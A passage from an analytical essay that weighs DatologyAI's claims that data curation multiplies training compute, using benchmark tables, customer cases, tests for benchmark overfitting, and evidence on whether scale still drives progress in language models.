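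The 145-fold figure counts only the training that combines images and text, for which DatologyAI used 25 billion tokens and Alibaba 4 trillion. It leaves out the training of the underlying language model. Joshi and colleagues list Qwen3-4B as the language model in both systems, and Carranza and colleagues estimate that it took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. Including that compute in both totals shrinks the difference from 145 times to about 1.1. A company that can download Qwen3-4B for free may reasonably leave out the compute used to train it, but then the 145-fold figure applies only to the last stage of building a model. The multiplier was smaller in the controlled experiment, where the curated model with 1 billion parameters beat the 4-billion-parameter baseline while using 4.4 times less compute.

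Morcos also said that a curated model did slightly better than Qwen3 on multilingual MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, with about 8 times less compute. By Carranza and colleagues' estimates, this ratio fits only one pair: DatologyAI's model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion. Training a small model for that long takes more compute than training a larger model to the same score, though the small model takes less compute to run. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that training can reduce is about 0.35 for the first model and 0.36 for the second. The formula therefore predicts that the two models would do about equally well if trained on the same kind of data. This applies the formula well beyond the models they trained, but the eightfold difference in compute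 could come entirely from the choice of model size.

Models of the same size make a fairer comparison. These are Carranza and colleagues' results for Spanish, where ARC consists of school science questions and Belebele tests reading comprehension:

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | ARC | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 4.8 × 10²² | 55% | 73% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 55% | 67% | 74% |
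| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 67% | 86% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 71% | 90% | 86% |

DatologyAI's model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 with one-fifteenth of the compute, and model size can't explain that. This is good evidence that better data helped, although Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 and the two models differ in other ways. The two larger Qwen models are well ahead of DatologyAI's, including one with half as many parameters. They used 18 and 35 times as much compute, and these results don't show how much compute DatologyAI would need to catch up.

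### What customers built

Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens that DatologyAI had curated from public sources. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, which keeps its running costs down. Morcos says it matches leading open models such as GLM-5 and Kimi on many tasks. He puts Arcee's total spending at less than $20 million, including salaries, research and several other models.

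Trinity Large shows that a small team can train a large model on DatologyAI's data, but it can't be used to measure the multiplier because Arcee didn't train a second Trinity on ordinary data. Morcos pointed out that a line through the multilingual scores of DatologyAI's two smaller models passes close to Trinity's score. That would be useful for planning a large run, but it doesn't show whether curation changes the exponent because there is no matching line for uncurated data.

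The second case is Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information. DatologyAI helped it with mid-training, a further stage of training on selected data. Morcos reported that mid-training on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the original pretraining, raised an open model's score on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, by about five points. He said general ability also improved because most of the tokens resembled the original pretraining data and only some were legal. The company's usual post-training then improved the model almost three times as much as it had without mid-training, he said. If this holds elsewhere, it is a benefit that pretraining multipliers don't measure.

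*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is Thomson Reuters' own account of a model family it developed with DatologyAI, starting from open Qwen models. These may not be the models Morcos described. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, but the company estimates that the whole programme cost about $40 million, including staff, experiments and legal experts. The larger model's average score on legal tasks rose from 73.3% to 78.4%, while its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%.

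These scores reflect mid-training and post-training together, so they don't isolate the effect of curation. On LegalBench, the larger Thomson model rose from 78.8% to 82.3%, but Snowdon, which Chen and colleagues describe as the same Qwen model realigned to different values, reached 82.8%. The smaller Thomson model fell from 80.3% to 79.9%. The larger model's improvement on LegalBench is therefore hard to attribute to legal training data.

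### Did DatologyAI tune its data to the tests?

DatologyAI acknowledges that selecting data by its effect on benchmarks may produce models that are good mainly at benchmarks. In 2024 it trained its filters on reference data "known to be in-domain with respect to our evaluation tasks" and gave extra weight to documents that resembled chosen target datasets. It says that it limited this extra weight and kept test questions out of the training data. It also argues that overfitting would have helped more in 0-shot tests than in 5-shot ones, but its average lead over the public datasets was larger in 5-shot tests (7.1 points) than in 0-shot tests (5.8 points).

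The last argument is suggestive at best, since data full of questions and answers could also teach a model to make better use of solved examples. Removing test questions from the training data stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still add new questions in the same style. Joshi and colleagues discarded a training example when both its image and its text closely matched a test item, or when the image alone matched and the text was uninformative. This removed 0.19% of the data.

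Held-out tests are a better check, and their results favour DatologyAI. Joshi and colleagues tested 2-billion-parameter models on nine benchmarks they had not used to shape the curation. Scores rose on all nine, by an average of 7.2 points. On the benchmarks that did shape the curation, the gain was 15.4 points, or 4.8 without grounding. If the data had merely fitted the tests, the held-out gain should have been much smaller. However, the company chose which benchmarks to hold out, and some of them test similar skills to the benchmarks that shaped the curation.

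### Evidence from outside the company

DatologyAI itself ran all the controlled comparisons above, and others can't repeat its curation because it relies on unpublished methods. Outsiders can test a finished model such as Trinity Large, but they can't easily find out which part of the pipeline made it good.

The DataComp-LM project published its data and methods. It found that changing only the details of the filter could raise the MMLU score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 35% to 44%. This supports Morcos's claim that selection matters a great deal at a fixed budget, and it comes from researchers who weren't selling a curation service. The filter was simple. DatologyAI describes it as a small text classifier trained on a set of instructions and answers and on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language.

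Effective public methods support Morcos's argument that data quality matters, but they reduce his company's advantage. In Maini and colleagues' test, Nvidia's rephrased data closed 4.5 points of the 7.1-point gap between RedPajama and BeyondWeb. Maini and colleagues also name GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 among the models whose developers have reported using rephrasing or benefiting from it. DatologyAI's published multipliers don't include a comparison with those developers' private datasets, which would be a much harder baseline than RedPajama.

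## Whether scale still dominates

Morcos's claim that data quality drives AI progress can mean three things: that curation saves compute, that it explains much of the progress so far, or that it can replace growth in compute. DatologyAI's controlled experiments are good evidence that curation reduces the compute needed, by a factor of about 3 compared with the better public datasets. But the experiments compare datasets at a fixed budget, so they can't show what drove past progress or whether developers could stop buying more compute.

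The critics in this section argue about filtering or scale in general and aren't replying to Morcos, so their arguments count against him only where he makes the claims they attack.

### Does strict filtering still pay in very large runs?

DatologyAI's controlled comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters. In a much larger run, a strict filter can leave so little text that the model has to read it many times. Suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the number of readings depends on the budget:

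| Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens needed | Readings of the filtered tenth | Readings of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.18 trillion | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 18 | 1.8 |

By Morcos's own measure, marginal information gain, a model learns little more from a document it has already trained on 17 times. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the developer may do better to include some of the mediocre documents that the filter removed. The best filter therefore gets looser as the compute budget grows.

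The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han make this argument about frontier models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They say strict filtering would force developers to repeat their data dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. Developers also make the shortage worse by training models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In the example above, a developer with 10²⁶ FLOPs who used ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter would need 58 trillion tokens, or 58 passes through the filtered set.

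Patel and Han add that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen data, while a large one may have enough to take in low-quality data and still learn from the rest. They offer this as a possibility, since their own models were small. The best direct evidence is Mohri and colleagues' finding that unfiltered text outperformed filtered text at high compute, but their strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens. The same reversal is plausible at the frontier, but these experiments can't establish where it would begin.

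Morcos proposes rephrasing as a way around the shortage. A developer can rewrite each good document in ten formats, which gives the model ten different texts to train on, and Morcos says the model then learns much more from the best documents. This should make repetition less wasteful, but rephrasing has a limit because all the information still comes from the original documents.

Morcos's advice on test runs also fits the idea that the right dataset depends on the budget. Developers usually test datasets on small models before a large run. A small run barely gets through the good documents once, so a strict filter can look best there even if it would leave the large run short of data. In his 2026 talk, Morcos recommended simulating "token scarcity" in the small runs, presumably by shrinking the pool so that the small model has to repeat its data as often as the large one will. He said this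 lets developers predict the results of a run with 50 or 100 times more compute. When his company curated data for Trinity Large, it supplied 17 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as Chinchilla used.

### How much past progress came from data?

Patel and Han also ran an experiment to separate improvements in data from other improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text corpus and an open training recipe, meaning the model's architecture and training settings. The corpora ran from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, and the recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They then trained models with combinations of old and new corpora and recipes, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

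At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44.

This result strongly supports Morcos, and it comes from people who weren't testing a curation product. The budget was also small enough that the comparison tested quality more than quantity. By the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The newer corpora therefore did better mostly because of what was in them. OpenWebText had also been curated. Its creators collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then filtered them and removed duplicates.

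Some of the 12-fold gain comes from crawling more of the web and extracting the text more cleanly, rather than from curation as Morcos practises it. A larger problem is that the experiment's models were very small. Qwen3-8B, itself a small model, took about 170,000 times as much compute as the largest runs, and the relative importance of data and recipes could be different at that scale.

Patel and Han give a reason to expect this. Much research on models removes obstacles to larger runs, such as unstable training or chips running out of memory. These obstacles don't arise in tiny runs, so tiny runs can't show the benefit of removing them. Other improvements save some compute in small runs and far more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which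 use only some of their parameters for each token. The design might cut compute 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4-fold at 10²⁵. If data gains shrink with scale while recipe gains grow, the ratio of 12 to 3.7 overstates data's contribution at the frontier.

The experiment also leaves out growth in compute, because it compares data and recipes at the same budget. "Mostly coming from data" in the title therefore refers to gains in efficiency, and compute grew much more than efficiency did. The largest run in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper was limited to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens, so it used at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Qwen3-8B used about 8,000 times as much. The two models had different purposes, so the comparison is rough, but a 12-fold gain in efficiency is much smaller than that increase in compute.

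Developers couldn't have used that compute without more text. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 4,000 times as many as OpenWebText contains. Data was indispensable to progress, but much of the need was for quantity, which is part of what people mean by scale.

### Can better data replace more compute?

Data curation can multiply the effective compute of large labs as well as small ones. Suppose a small lab has 10²⁴ FLOPs and curation that multiplies its effective compute by 10, while a large lab has 10²⁶ FLOPs and curation that multiplies its effective compute by only 5. The small lab gets the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOPs on baseline data, and the large lab gets 5 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times as much. To catch up, the small lab would need curation that multiplied its compute by 500.

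Because of diminishing returns, a 50-fold advantage makes only a modest difference in loss. With Kaplan's compute exponent of about 0.05, it lowers the large lab's loss by 18%. If the two labs had equally good curation, the large lab's hundredfold advantage would lower it by 21%, so the small lab's twice-as-good multiplier closes only a small part of the gap.

If Morcos is right that curation raises the exponent, it also makes compute more valuable. With an exponent of 0.10, a hundredfold advantage in compute would lower the loss by 37%. The same difference in compute would then put two labs that both curated well further apart in loss than two that didn't. Morcos can accept this, because he objects to adding *unselected* data and compute, but it gives labs a reason to buy more compute as well as to curate.

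Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a company that made its training more efficient and also scaled it up. Magic, a start-up that builds coding agents, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less compute, for about $0.5 million. It then used ten times more compute, at a cost of about $4 million, and beat every public open base model at predicting text. The extra compute cut the error by about 4% on private code, 6% on research papers and 9% on mathematical reasoning. The 50-fold saving comes from the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much data curation contributed. Even after finding such a large saving, Magic still thought a tenfold increase in compute was worth the money, and it plans to keep scaling.

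Morcos answers that most companies aren't trying to match the largest lab at everything. He told his 2026 audience that no single dataset is best for every purpose, and that a company wanting a good legal model needs more legal data than healthcare data. A small model that does one job well may be worth more to that company than a large model that does everything.

This reply is stronger when the compute used to run a model is counted too. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so a model that has generated more than about three times as many tokens as it was trained on has used more compute running than training. A company with many users can therefore save more compute by making the model smaller than by training it more efficiently. Shorter answers also save compute. According to Morcos, his company's vision-language models give shorter answers than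 their rivals and roughly match Qwen3.5 with 35 times fewer FLOPs per correct answer.

This is a good reason for a company to pay for curation, but scale still matters. Thomson Reuters built its legal models from Qwen models, and DatologyAI built its vision-language models on Qwen3. Narrow models like these can save their owners a great deal of compute because another developer, in both cases Alibaba, has already paid for the large training run.

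Curation would also have to keep improving to replace growth in compute across the whole field. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain over six years is about 1.5-fold a year, or a doubling every 20 months. They point out that the web doesn't grow on demand and that developers can only improve a fixed dataset so much. They say the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data can't extend the supply, but they didn't test synthetic data and have no particular reason to think it will fail.

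AI could also speed up data research. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error, changing the dataset, training a model and seeing how it does. This fits Morcos's view that people are bad at judging data and should leave the job to automatic methods. But every trial requires a training run, so the lab with the most compute could try the most datasets.

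### Did scaling fail?

In August 2025, Morcos called GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 failures of "mega models". A year later, OpenAI published data that can be used to check part of this claim.

The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also argues for scale. He argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. To predict the next line of a proof or a program, a model has to learn some of the reasoning behind it. Like Sutton, whose bitter lesson Morcos accepts, Pachocki puts general learning ahead of techniques for particular skills.

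Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measured it for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these results. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

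The slowdown Morcos noticed was therefore real. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But GPT-4.5, one of Morcos's two examples of failure, was the exception. It was larger than the models released around the same time, and its loss was about as low as that of the much later GPT-5.5. It may have disappointed its users, but its extra size lowered its loss, as scaling laws predict. Pretraining then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, so if Morcos meant that it could not improve much further, he was wrong.

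These results don't show that adding raw compute caused the recovery. OpenAI plotted loss against time, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOPs. Under a power law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall ever more slowly. A sevenfold acceleration would require a sudden jump in compute, a much better training method, or both.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its "Spud" model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw thinks OpenAI first fixed its pretraining problems and added the improvements it had saved up, then used its spare compute for a series of larger runs. gw considers this the best explanation so far but doesn't claim to know that it is right. If it is, those two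 years are poor evidence that larger runs don't work, because OpenAI was having trouble carrying them out.

Better data could also explain some of the improvement. OpenAI measured the loss on code, so adding more code to the training data would lower it even if the model improved at nothing else. Raschka gives the choice of how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains, and Morcos would call that choice curation. Plotting the loss against FLOPs would separate the effect of compute from everything else, but it would not separate the effect of data from that of other improvements.

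Progress in the flat years may also have been faster than it looks. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. But one change of tokenizer in 2024 wouldn't explain the sharp fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

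Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and it also falls. The author, Jared Kaplan, led the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference.

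In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much of this progress does not show up in pretraining loss. When the loss of the underlying base model stayed the same, open reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

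Some of that improvement could still come from curation, since data selected by methods like D4 can make a model better at particular tasks without lowering its loss on general text.
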